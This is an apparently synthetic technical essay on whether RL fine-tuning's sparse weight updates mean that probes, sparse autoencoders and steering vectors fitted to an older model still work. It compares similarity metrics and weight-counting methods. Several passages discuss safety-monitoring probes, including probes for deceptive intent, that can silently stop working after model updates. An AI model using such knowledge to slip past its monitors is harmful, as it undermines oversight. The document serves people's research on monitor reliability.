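# Whether sparse parameter updates imply preserved internal representations

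## The argument from few changed weights to unchanged features

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to make a model better at mathematics or code. In reinforcement learning (RL), one form of fine-tuning, the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL leaves most of a model's stored parameters effectively unchanged. It takes several more premises to conclude that the inside of the model is also much as it was, and that tools researchers built to inspect the old model will still work on the new one.

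### Weights, activations and features

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this computation. There are usually billions of them, and they stay fixed after training, whatever the input. Most are arranged in large matrices, which form a stack of layers. The text enters as one vector per token. Each layer multiplies the incoming vectors by its matrices, applies some nonlinear functions, and adds the result to a running sum, called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer.

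An activation is the vector a layer produces for a given input. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, each activation in the residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers. The same weights produce different activations for different prompts. A layer's representation is the whole mapping from inputs to activations, including how it places inputs relative to one another.

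A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in activation space. The simplest method is to subtract one average activation from another. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) subtracts a model's average activation on safe prompts from its average activation on prompts that ask for something unsafe. The difference, rescaled to length one, is that model's "safety direction".

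One can detect a feature with a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes an activation $x$ and computes a score $w \cdot x + b$. The weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ are fitted to a few hundred labelled examples. Only the component of $x$ along $w$ affects the score, so an activation can change a lot in directions perpendicular to $w$ without changing the probe's output. Probing began as a way to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how others have since used probes for live safety monitoring, for instance to catch deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than a classifier that works on the text. When a model changes, its operators can keep using the old probe (a fixed probe) or fit a new one on the new model's activations (a refitted probe).

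A sparse autoencoder does something similar for thousands of features at once, and without labels. In the standard form, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out, it turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

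ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero for any one input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, which researchers try to interpret by looking at the texts for which its feature strength is high.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of some vector $v$, the steering vector, to the activations at a layer while the model runs. For example, it can make the outputs more positive in sentiment. People often use a probe's direction as $v$, but the best direction for detecting a feature may be mediocre for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the best direction for each task, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts, and found that the two directions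 differed in every model they tested. So "the feature is still there" can mean that a probe still detects it or that a steering vector can still change the corresponding behaviour, and these have to be checked separately.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RL

The usual alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two training objectives side by side. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimises

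$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y|x)],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_\beta$ is whatever source supplied the answers. RL with policy gradients, the common family of methods, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)].$$

RL differs in two ways. First, the answers are on-policy data, meaning that the current version of the model being trained, $\pi$, generates them. Second, RL weights each answer by its advantage $A(x,y)$, which is its reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

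For example, the mathematics experiment in *RL's Razor* used the same questions for SFT and RL. For SFT, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses per question from DeepSeek R1, a different and larger model, and kept one that reached the right final answer for the small model to imitate. For RL, the small model made 64 attempts at each question and received only a success or failure mark for each, so training reinforced some of its own solutions.

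Papers in this literature use the term "RL" loosely. For example, the seven algorithms studied by Mukherjee and colleagues include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and does no sampling during training.

Either kind of training changes how likely the model is to give each answer. The standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the original model, on the question "Is 91 prime?", answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.5, and that after fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. For each answer, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and average these using the new probabilities as weights:

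$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it would be zero if the probabilities had stayed at 0.5 and 0.5, because both logarithms would be zero. It also depends on which model comes first. Averaging the old-over-new logarithms with the old probabilities gives 0.223 for the same example. Mukherjee and colleagues use the first order when they describe the divergence as a penalty that some RL algorithms add to keep a model near its starting point, while the main predictor in *RL's Razor* uses the second. Averaging the divergence over many prompts gives the model's output shift, which is calculated without using activations and means little unless the prompts are specified.

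### The argument in steps

The starting observation concerns update sparsity, the fraction of parameters whose stored value is the same before and after fine-tuning. With $\theta^0$ for the old parameters, $\theta^1$ for the new ones and $n$ for their number, Mukherjee and colleagues define it as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ from zero. In practice one also has to state a tolerance, a gap below which two stored values count as equal. A sparse update does not make the model itself sparse: the weights that stay put are mostly not zero, and they go on contributing to every computation.

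The argument from this count to the tools then runs as follows.

1. RL changes few of a model's weights.
2. If few weights change, activations change little.
3. If activations change little, features keep their directions and their roles.
4. So probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors made for the original model still work.

Each step is about a different kind of thing. The first is about the number of parameters changed. The second is about the distance between the old and new models' activations on the same input. The third is about what those activations encode and the role of each feature, meaning what later layers do with it. A steering vector depends on that role because adding it has an effect only through those later layers. The conclusion is about instruments that were fitted earlier and have not been changed since.

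The steps of this argument come from different sources. The first has a good deal of direct evidence, starting with Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that 5% to 30% of parameters changed. They also retrained models with all the other parameters frozen. The retrained models matched or beat the fully fine-tuned ones on their tests and had nearly identical parameter values. They write that their results support recent findings that "RL better preserves the pretrained capabilities compared to SFT", and suggest a reason, "potentially by updating substantially fewer parameters". When they repeat the point after their comparison with SFT, they write "possibly" instead of "potentially".

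That claim is about capabilities, meaning what a model can do when tested. Extending it to features requires assuming that a model which still passes the same tests does so with the same internal directions. Inferring unchanged features directly from the weights requires steps 2 and 3.

In at least one paper, the wording has already shifted from unchanged weights to unchanged knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, Balashov (2025) writes that RL from human feedback may preserve pretrained knowledge because it "simply leaves most weights (and thus knowledge) unchanged". The paper adds little as evidence, since it repeats the work of Mukherjee and colleagues almost point by point and its citations often lead to the wrong paper.

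Other researchers keep their claims closer to what they measured. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that the mechanisms by which RL shapes representations "remain poorly understood". They do claim that RL preserves the spectrum of the weight matrices, meaning their singular values, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. This is a claim about weights, so it belongs with step 1.

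In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report both the premise and the conclusion of step 2, but they do not infer one from the other. They found that RL changed roughly 5% of parameters. Separately, they ran identical texts through the models before and after RL and compared the activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two models place the same inputs relative to one another. The activations matched nearly perfectly. Because CKA measures geometry, this result leaves open how well a particular probe would work after RL.

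Tsatsos comes closest to step 4, naming the idea behind it the "preserved-representation assumption". It holds that a model trained from a base model keeps the base's representation of harmfulness closely enough that a linear classifier fitted on the base can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Tsatsos motivates the assumption with earlier studies of how fine-tuning changes a model's internal computations, not with sparsity. Tsatsos mentions sparsity when explaining why the study excludes models trained with RL alone. In a preliminary run, their activations had moved too little from the base model's to test whether a probe survives change, which Tsatsos notes is consistent with the sparse updates in Mukherjee and colleagues. This comparison treats the number of changed weights and the shift in activations as two signs of the same small change.

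### What depends on the answer

Probes take little compute to run, and companies increasingly attach them to deployed models to flag harmful requests or deceptive answers. The models keep changing while the probes stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) describes an "implicit contract" that the representation a probe relies on will stay stable through every update. Duan tested this assumption for quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, and for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a low-rank update (a sum of a few outer products, so that the change to a weight matrix acts on only a few input directions). Duan did not test RL. A failure would be easy to miss because a probe that no longer fits its model still returns a score for every prompt, and detecting the problem requires running the probe on fresh labelled examples.

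Replacing a single probe is more a nuisance than a barrier. According to Tsatsos, it involves collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new model's activations and fitting the probe again. But each of the four base models in that study had at least two successors within months, and an outside auditor may have many probes to maintain.

Sparse autoencoders take far more compute to train than probes do, so reusing them is more tempting. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies public autoencoders for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to versions of it fine-tuned on four different tasks. The autoencoders are kept frozen to measure how the model changes, since any change in their outputs must then come from the model. An auditor who wants to know which features are active in the new model also needs the old feature labels to still be right.

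Steering vectors raise the same issue. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports transferring vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between related models, which is appealing because reuse takes almost no extra compute. In most cases, the vectors kept some of their benefit. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the base model 28% of the gain it got from its own vectors.

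If the four-step argument were sound, people could skip much of this checking. Measuring update sparsity only requires subtracting one set of weights from the other, without running the model, choosing test prompts or labeling anything. High sparsity would then be enough to show that every old probe and steering vector still works. If any step fails, people could see high sparsity and trust monitors that have stopped working.

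Shenfeld and colleagues instead argue that RL forgets less than SFT because on-policy training shifts the model's outputs less, as measured by KL divergence from the original model on the new task. If the same explanation applies to features, representations should stay intact when the output shift is small, however many weights have changed.

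## What it means for a representation to be preserved

"Preserved" can mean at least six things, and a fine-tuned model can pass the test for one and fail the test for another. Most of the tests use the same setup, in which the same $n$ texts are run through the old and new models and one activation is recorded per text at one layer. The old activations form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the new ones the rows of a matrix $Y$, each with $d$ columns (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). The senses below are ordered roughly from strict to loose, though not every pair can be ranked by strictness.

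### Activations, directions and information

In the strictest sense, a representation is preserved only if it does not change, so $Y = X$. The natural measure of departure from this is $\|Y-X\|_F / \|X\|_F$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It counts every transformation of $X$ as a change. Nearly all training will raise it above zero, so it is more useful for measuring how much a representation has changed than for deciding whether it has been preserved.

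In a looser sense, a particular direction is preserved for monitoring if a fixed probe still works. The test applies the old $w$ and $b$ to fresh labelled examples in the new model, computing $w \cdot y + b$ for each and checking the accuracy. Success with one probe is evidence only about that probe's direction, but if every possible fixed probe gave its old scores, $Y$ would have to equal $X$. A more lenient test drops the threshold and reports the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A deployed monitor does need the threshold, which determines when it raises an alarm.

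A still looser standard requires only that the new activations $Y$ match the old activations $X$ up to an invertible linear map $A$, so that $Y = XA$. Any linear probe $w$ can then be refitted to give exactly its old scores, because setting $w' = A^{-1}w$ gives $Yw' = XAA^{-1}w = Xw$. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use a notion of equivalence much like this one, because under a mild condition it is all that identical output distributions guarantee.

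Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how close two sets of activations come to this. It finds one direction in each model such that the projections onto them correlate as strongly as possible across the texts, then a further pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, summarise the $p$ correlations $\rho_i$ by their mean square:

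$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p},$$

where $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the columns of $X$ and $Y$, after subtracting each column's mean. They also prove a limit on every score that ignores invertible linear maps: once a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are texts, the score no longer depends on which representation it is. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, CCA would typically report a perfect match between any two models. Refitted probes have the same weakness. A probe with 4,096 weights can generally separate 1,000 examples under any labels whatsoever, so only its accuracy on held-out examples counts.

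The definition of similarity can drop the requirement of linearity too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if, given either one, the other adds no information about the input. Any reversible transformation of the activations meets this definition, even if no linear probe could decode the result. So when a refitted linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't decode.

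### Relative geometry

Kornblith and colleagues also objected to ignoring all linear maps. Distances between examples depend mostly on a few high-variance directions, and these distances are similar in networks trained from different random starts. A score that ignores scale gives a match in a low-variance direction as much weight as a match in a high-variance one. They proposed comparing the relative geometry of the examples instead.

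Let $K = XX^\top$, so that entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the old activations for texts $i$ and $j$, and let $L = YY^\top$. Centre both with $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, giving $\bar K = HKH$ and $\bar L = HLH$. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

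where the right-hand form assumes that the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero. In other words, CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities. It ignores rotations and reflections of the whole space, multiplication of all activations by one number, and the addition of one vector to all of them. It does not ignore other linear maps, such as stretching a single coordinate.

CKA counts every pair of texts, including pairs with nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, wanted a less strict standard. Their example is that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. Their score, CKNNA, keeps only near neighbours. Let $\alpha_{KL}(i,j)$ be 1 if text $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $i$ in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then

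$$A(K,L) = \sum_{i \neq j}\alpha_{KL}(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}, \qquad \text{CKNNA}(K,L) = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}.$$

It ignores the same rotations and uniform rescalings as CKA, and also most of what happens between distant texts.

Read literally, the term $A(K,K)$ in the denominator covers all the neighbours in the old model, whether or not they are still neighbours in the new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues use CKNNA to argue that RL disturbs representations less than SFT, but the denominator in their printed formula covers only the shared neighbours. Suppose $k$ is 10, each text keeps five of its ten neighbours, and all the centred similarities among neighbours are about equal. The formula of Huh and colleagues then gives about 0.5, whereas the one in *RL's Razor* gives about 1, because it leaves the lost neighbours out of the denominator as well as the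 numerator. If the code behind the RL comparison follows the printed formula, its scores could stay high even when many neighbours have changed.

Exactly equal geometry is a stricter condition than equal information. If CKA is exactly 1, then $Y$ is a rotated, rescaled and possibly shifted copy of $X$, so a refitted probe will work. But neither equal geometry nor the success of a fixed probe implies the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) formalizes such comparisons. It defines one criterion as stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second, and it proves that for some pairs of criteria, neither is stronger. For example, two models can agree on every text's nearest neighbours but disagree on the minimum spanning tree (the shortest set of links that joins all the texts), or the reverse.

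### Causal role and frequency of use

Steering is one test of a feature's causal role in the later layers. Adding a vector $v$ with strength $s$ has the effect

$$\Delta(v,s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m(h(x)+s v) - m(h(x))\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $m$ is some measure of behaviour after the later layers have run, such as the log-probability of a refusal. The ablation test removes the feature instead. It replaces $h$ with $h - (v\cdot h)v$, for $v$ of length one, and measures what changes. The role is preserved if these effects are the same in both models. The test ignores any change to the activations that makes no difference to the effect.

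A representation can be preserved in the other senses even if steering no longer has the same effect. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the last few layers of a model, all of them after layer 10. The activations at layer 10 are then identical, so similarity there is perfect and every old probe works, but adding a vector at layer 10 may have a quite different effect because the layers that respond to it have changed.

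Model stitching, another functional test, feeds one network's early activations through a fitted map into another network's later layers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports stitches that perform well even though the mapped activations have much lower CKA with those they replace. A stitch can also fail despite high CKA. Rotating a well-matched set of activations does not change its CKA, but most rotations ruin the stitch because trained networks do not work on arbitrarily rotated inputs.

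The loosest sense is frequency of use. For a feature with strength $f_j(x)$, from a sparse autoencoder for example, it is the share of inputs on which the feature is active:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f_j(x_i) > \tau\},$$

with $\tau$ a stated cutoff. It ignores which inputs activate the feature and what the feature does, so a feature could fire as often as before on entirely different texts. The choice of texts matters as well. If each model runs on its own answers, $q_j$ can rise simply because the new model writes about different things. Feeding both models the same texts removes that cause.

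### Rotation, rescaling and a missing feature

Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first coordinate is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. The second is $+1$ for English and $-1$ for French, and is unrelated to truth. The probe $w=(1,0)$, $b=0$ detects truth perfectly. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2,x_1)$, the old probe's score becomes $-x_2$, which tracks language, and the probe is right half the time. A refitted probe, $w'=(0,1)$, detects truth perfectly again.

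Linear CKA stays at exactly 1. With $R$ for the rotation matrix,

$$YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top,$$

so the two tables of similarities are the same table. Nothing here depends on having two dimensions, since one can rotate every pair of coordinates in a larger layer in the same way. Smaller rotations do less harm. At an angle $\theta$ the old probe's score is $x_1\cos\theta - x_2\sin\theta$, so in this example it makes no mistakes below 45 degrees and drops to chance just above. CKA is 1 at every angle, which means that it cannot distinguish a harmless rotation from a ruinous one.

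Uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change any direction and keeps CKA at 1, but it can still break probes and steering. Suppose a probe computes $w\cdot x$, which is 3 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones, and flags anything above 2. If fine-tuning halves all the activations, the values become 1.5 and 0.5, so the probe flags nothing, even though its AUROC is still perfect. A steering vector, meanwhile, becomes too strong. A vector of length 2 is a fifth of an activation of length 10, but two fifths of one of length 5, and the relative size is what matters because models like Llama normalise the length of the residual stream before each layer uses it. Once detected, both faults are easy to fix by lowering the threshold and shrinking the vector.

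The last example is about a feature that really has gone. Let the activations have 100 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and delete one. For a large number of texts, $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 \approx 99n^2$, $\|X^\top X\|_F \approx \sqrt{100}\,n$ and $\|Y^\top Y\|_F \approx \sqrt{99}\,n$. So

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{99}{\sqrt{100}\sqrt{99}} = \sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995.$$

When one of the 100 coordinates is deleted, a probe for it performs at chance, and refitting the probe cannot help because the other 99 carry no information about it. CCA detects this loss no better than CKA does, because the 99 remaining pairs of directions correlate perfectly and the mean correlation is 1. CKA falls to 0.9 only after 19 of the 100 coordinates are deleted.

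Unequal variances make this worse. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of the disturbed component's variance. If the deleted coordinate had a variance of 0.1, deleting it would lower CKA by about 0.00005 instead of 0.005. If one coordinate had a variance of 100 and the other 99 each had a variance of 1, CKA would still be 0.995 after deleting all 99.

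### How far to trust the scores

The most cited criticism of CKA is mainly that its scores can be too low. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear classifier to an image classifier's last-hidden-layer activations for 10,000 training images. They then moved a subset of the activations in a direction that crossed no decision boundary. CKA between the original and altered sets fell to nearly zero, while the same linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both. Moving a single activation also lowered the score, but it had to be moved a long way.

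*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating features can drive it towards zero. So a low score after SFT would not by itself show that features have disappeared.

An inflated CKA score could wrongly support the claim that RL preserves features. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained normally, one trained on random labels and one with no training. The early layers of the normal network had fairly high CKA with those of the other two, although their filters looked nothing alike and their features were not equally useful to probes. They also retrained a network to raise the CKA between all of its layers, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. In another test, they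 made the chart of layer-by-layer CKA values resemble a Christmas tree, again with 85.5% accuracy. Nobody trains language models to manipulate CKA in this way, so the retraining experiments are evidence of what CKA can miss rather than of what fine-tuning does.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested a case like the missing-feature example on real activations. They took ten copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random starts, and deleted more and more of the lowest-variance components from each representation, up to 767. They then checked which similarity score best tracked the accuracy of sentiment probes. A weighted form of CCA did best, followed by Procrustes distance (the distance that remains after the best rotation). CKA came third, well behind the other two. However, CKA led on some of their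 other benchmarks, and every score they tried had some relation to function.

CKA is also not very sensitive to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that, for small changes, the drop in CKA is at most proportional to the square of their size. If all coordinates have equal variance, adding independent noise a tenth as large as the activations still leaves CKA at about 0.99. The paper calls this robustness, which is reasonable if the goal is to ignore noise, but it is a drawback if a small change might affect a monitor.

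High scores can also come from having too few texts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the average CKA between unrelated representations is above zero and grows with $d/n$, the ratio of dimensions to texts. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about 0.80 with 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions. The effect is smaller for real activations because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The chance level for neighbour overlap is only $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 texts.

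Gröger and colleagues correct for chance similarity by shuffling the texts of one model many times, recomputing the score each time, and rescaling the real score so that chance level becomes zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA instead. Shi and colleagues dispute one conclusion that Gröger and colleagues drew from their correction, that large models do not converge in global geometry. They argue that calibrating the best match over many pairs of layers can make the trend towards convergence vanish, and they find that the trend keeps its direction at fixed layers. Comparing each layer of a base model with the same layer of its fine-tuned version can avoid this dispute. Shi and colleagues also point out that, at a fixed $k$, a larger set of texts tests neighbours at a finer scale.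 CKNNA values from studies with different $k$ or $n$ are therefore hard to compare.

*Contravariance Theory* proves that high linear CKA implies high similarity by Procrustes and by regularised linear regression, so a high score with enough texts does mean broad agreement. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular scores amount to the average agreement between linear decoders over a broad distribution of decoding targets, which is why losing one of 100 equal directions hardly changes the score. The average is a reasonable summary of a layer, but a safety monitor depends on one particular direction. Davari and colleagues did not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, since many uses never encounter the transformations they built, but they advised using several measures together. When the question is whether a feature is preserved,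 at least one of those measures should test that feature directly.

### What each use needs

A probe trained before the update keeps working only if the direction it reads survives, along with the scale and offset along that direction. A steering vector from before the update also depends on the later layers. Knowledge can survive in new directions, so a broken probe does not show that the model has forgotten anything. A lower benchmark score is not conclusive either. Shenfeld and colleagues note that it can reflect a superficial mismatch in answer format, and they examined representations for that reason.

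| Use | What must be preserved | Direct test | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with an old probe | The probe's direction, and the scale and offset along it | Accuracy of the fixed probe, at its old threshold, on fresh labelled examples from the new model | High CKA or CKNNA; a refitted probe that works |
| Steering with an old vector | The vector's causal role, including how later layers respond to it | Effect of the old vector, at its old strength, on the new model's behaviour | Identical activations at that layer; a fixed probe that works |
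| Retained knowledge | The information and the model's ability to use it, in whatever directions | Performance on questions that need the knowledge, in a familiar format; inside the model, a refitted probe together with ablation | High CKA or CKNNA; a refitted probe without ablation |

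## How many weights change, and what the count depends on

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published weights from before and after training for ten RL-trained models and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. In three models trained with SFT, only 6% to 15% had not changed. They counted two stored values as equal if they differed by at most $10^{-5}$. Short training cannot fully explain the RL results, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through more than 8,000 RL steps and still kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged. The 68.5% to 96.0% range leaves out mistral-orpo-alpha, an RL-trained model in the paper's appendix that kept only 53.2% unchanged.

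The retraining experiment used the same data and settings as the first run, but set gradients to zero at each step for the weights that the first run had not changed, which froze them. One retraining run used DPO and the other used PRIME, an on-policy RL algorithm. The retrained DPO model scored 1.6 points higher on average than the fully trained one, and 94.0% of their weights matched to within $10^{-5}$. For PRIME, the figures were 2.4 points and 90.5%.

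Much of that agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights barely moved in either run. If the DPO run was as sparse as the released DPO model (81.4%), only about two thirds of the weights that were free to move ended up at the same value. All the weights matched to within $10^{-4}$, but two copies of a weight that each moved by less than $5\times10^{-5}$ would pass this test even if they moved in opposite directions. The experiment is still good evidence that the model could improve at its task without any change to the frozen weights, though it doesn't explain why those weights barely move in ordinary training.

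The updates are sparse but nearly full-rank. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, their average rank was over 99% of the maximum, so they are unlike the low-rank updates that LoRA learns.

### Rounding and tolerance

All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 stored mantissa bits. The format has 128 evenly spaced values between consecutive powers of two, so large weights have coarser spacing than small ones. Near 0.05 the spacing is $2^{-12}$, or about $2.4\times10^{-4}$. If training moves a weight of that size by less than half the spacing, rounding returns it to its old value and it counts as unchanged.

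Near $10^{-4}$, bfloat16 values are only about $5\times10^{-7}$ apart, so bfloat16 can represent much smaller changes, but the tolerance can hide them. With a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, a weight of $10^{-4}$ could grow by nearly 10%, passing about 20 representable values, and still be counted as unchanged. This affects only weights smaller than about 0.002, because above that bfloat16 values are more than $10^{-5}$ apart.

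Language models have many weights that small. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered the tolerance to $10^{-8}$, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in the model with the 96.0% figure, and from 80.8% to 52.5% in a model trained with PPO, another RL algorithm. The share hardly changed in other models, and the lowest figure in the main range went from 68.5% to 68.1%.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

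$$|w' - w| \le 10^{-3}\max(|w|,|w'|).$$

Different bfloat16 values are always at least 0.39% apart, so only weights with identical stored values count as unchanged. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in the models examined, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but its figures are often well below the earlier ones.

The share of weights counted as unchanged can vary greatly with the measure, even for a single model. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on mathematics. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.9%, using the $10^{-5}$ tolerance on what appears to be the same pair of checkpoints.

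The length of training also matters, although researchers disagree about how much. Mukherjee and colleagues saw sparsity fall and then level off at around 80% during one PRIME run, and suspected that more training would make little difference. But the lowest sparsity figures for RL in Zhu and colleagues' survey, 38.4% and 36.3%, are for two versions of ProRL, an unusually long RL project on mathematics, code and other tasks.

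### Number format, learning rate and optimizer

If rounding hides most of the changes, a finer number format should reveal them. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, whose 23 stored mantissa bits make the spacing between representable values 65,536 times finer. They report that these models performed identically but that their updates were not sparse at all. This is the most direct test of whether sparsity matters for performance, although they describe it in one sentence and give no figures.

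Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping bfloat16 and raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that more updates would be large enough to survive rounding. Sparsity largely disappeared, but they again give no number.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used RL on mathematics problems to train five models from three families, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used a common setup in which the training software updates a master copy of the weights in float32 and converts it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same.

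Mukherjee and colleagues wrote that about 70% of weights in the PRIME run stayed "untouched" throughout training, and took an unchanged stored weight to mean a zero gradient. But Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients and found that nearly all of the weights received updates, most of them too small to change the stored value.

A single step has to move a weight $w$ by roughly $|w|/256$ to change its bfloat16 value. Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate or less. At the learning rate Miahi and Belilovsky use, $3\times10^{-6}$, a typical step is too small to change any weight larger in magnitude than about $8\times10^{-4}$, and most weights in these models are larger than that. Even allowing for steps ten times as big, they predict from weight sizes alone that 95% to 98% of weights will show no change after a step.

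Their 99% is a count for a single step, so it isn't comparable with the earlier counts for whole training runs. Small updates accumulate in the float32 master copy and can eventually move a weight across a rounding boundary. A weight that starts at a bfloat16 value near 0.05 would need about 41 steps of $3\times10^{-6}$ in the same direction to cross one.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same effect in a 30-billion-parameter model. In five RL settings, 99.3% to 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same between synchronisations, and this sparsity appeared only when the software converted the float32 weights to bfloat16. With the same training, converting to float16, which has 10 mantissa bits, lowered the figure to 97.6%, so the share of changed weights was several times as large.

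The optimizer can shift the count even further. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, so that weights with tiny gradients still move about as far as the others. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) just multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so weights with tiny gradients hardly move. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared the two, along with RMSProp, which rescales steps as Adam does but has no momentum. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics and averaged its scores on six benchmarks:

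| Optimizer | Weights unchanged | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 86.47% | 71.1 |
| AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 91.30% | 69.5 |
| SGD | 99.99% | 70.0 |

AdamW changed about 870 times as many weights as SGD but scored half a point lower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, SGD scored slightly lower than AdamW at the same answer length (56.8 against 58.2), so SGD's scores are similar to AdamW's, not consistently better. There is no sign that a model needs to change 9% of its weights to get the benefit of this training, or that changing only 0.01% helps.

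### The effect of training data

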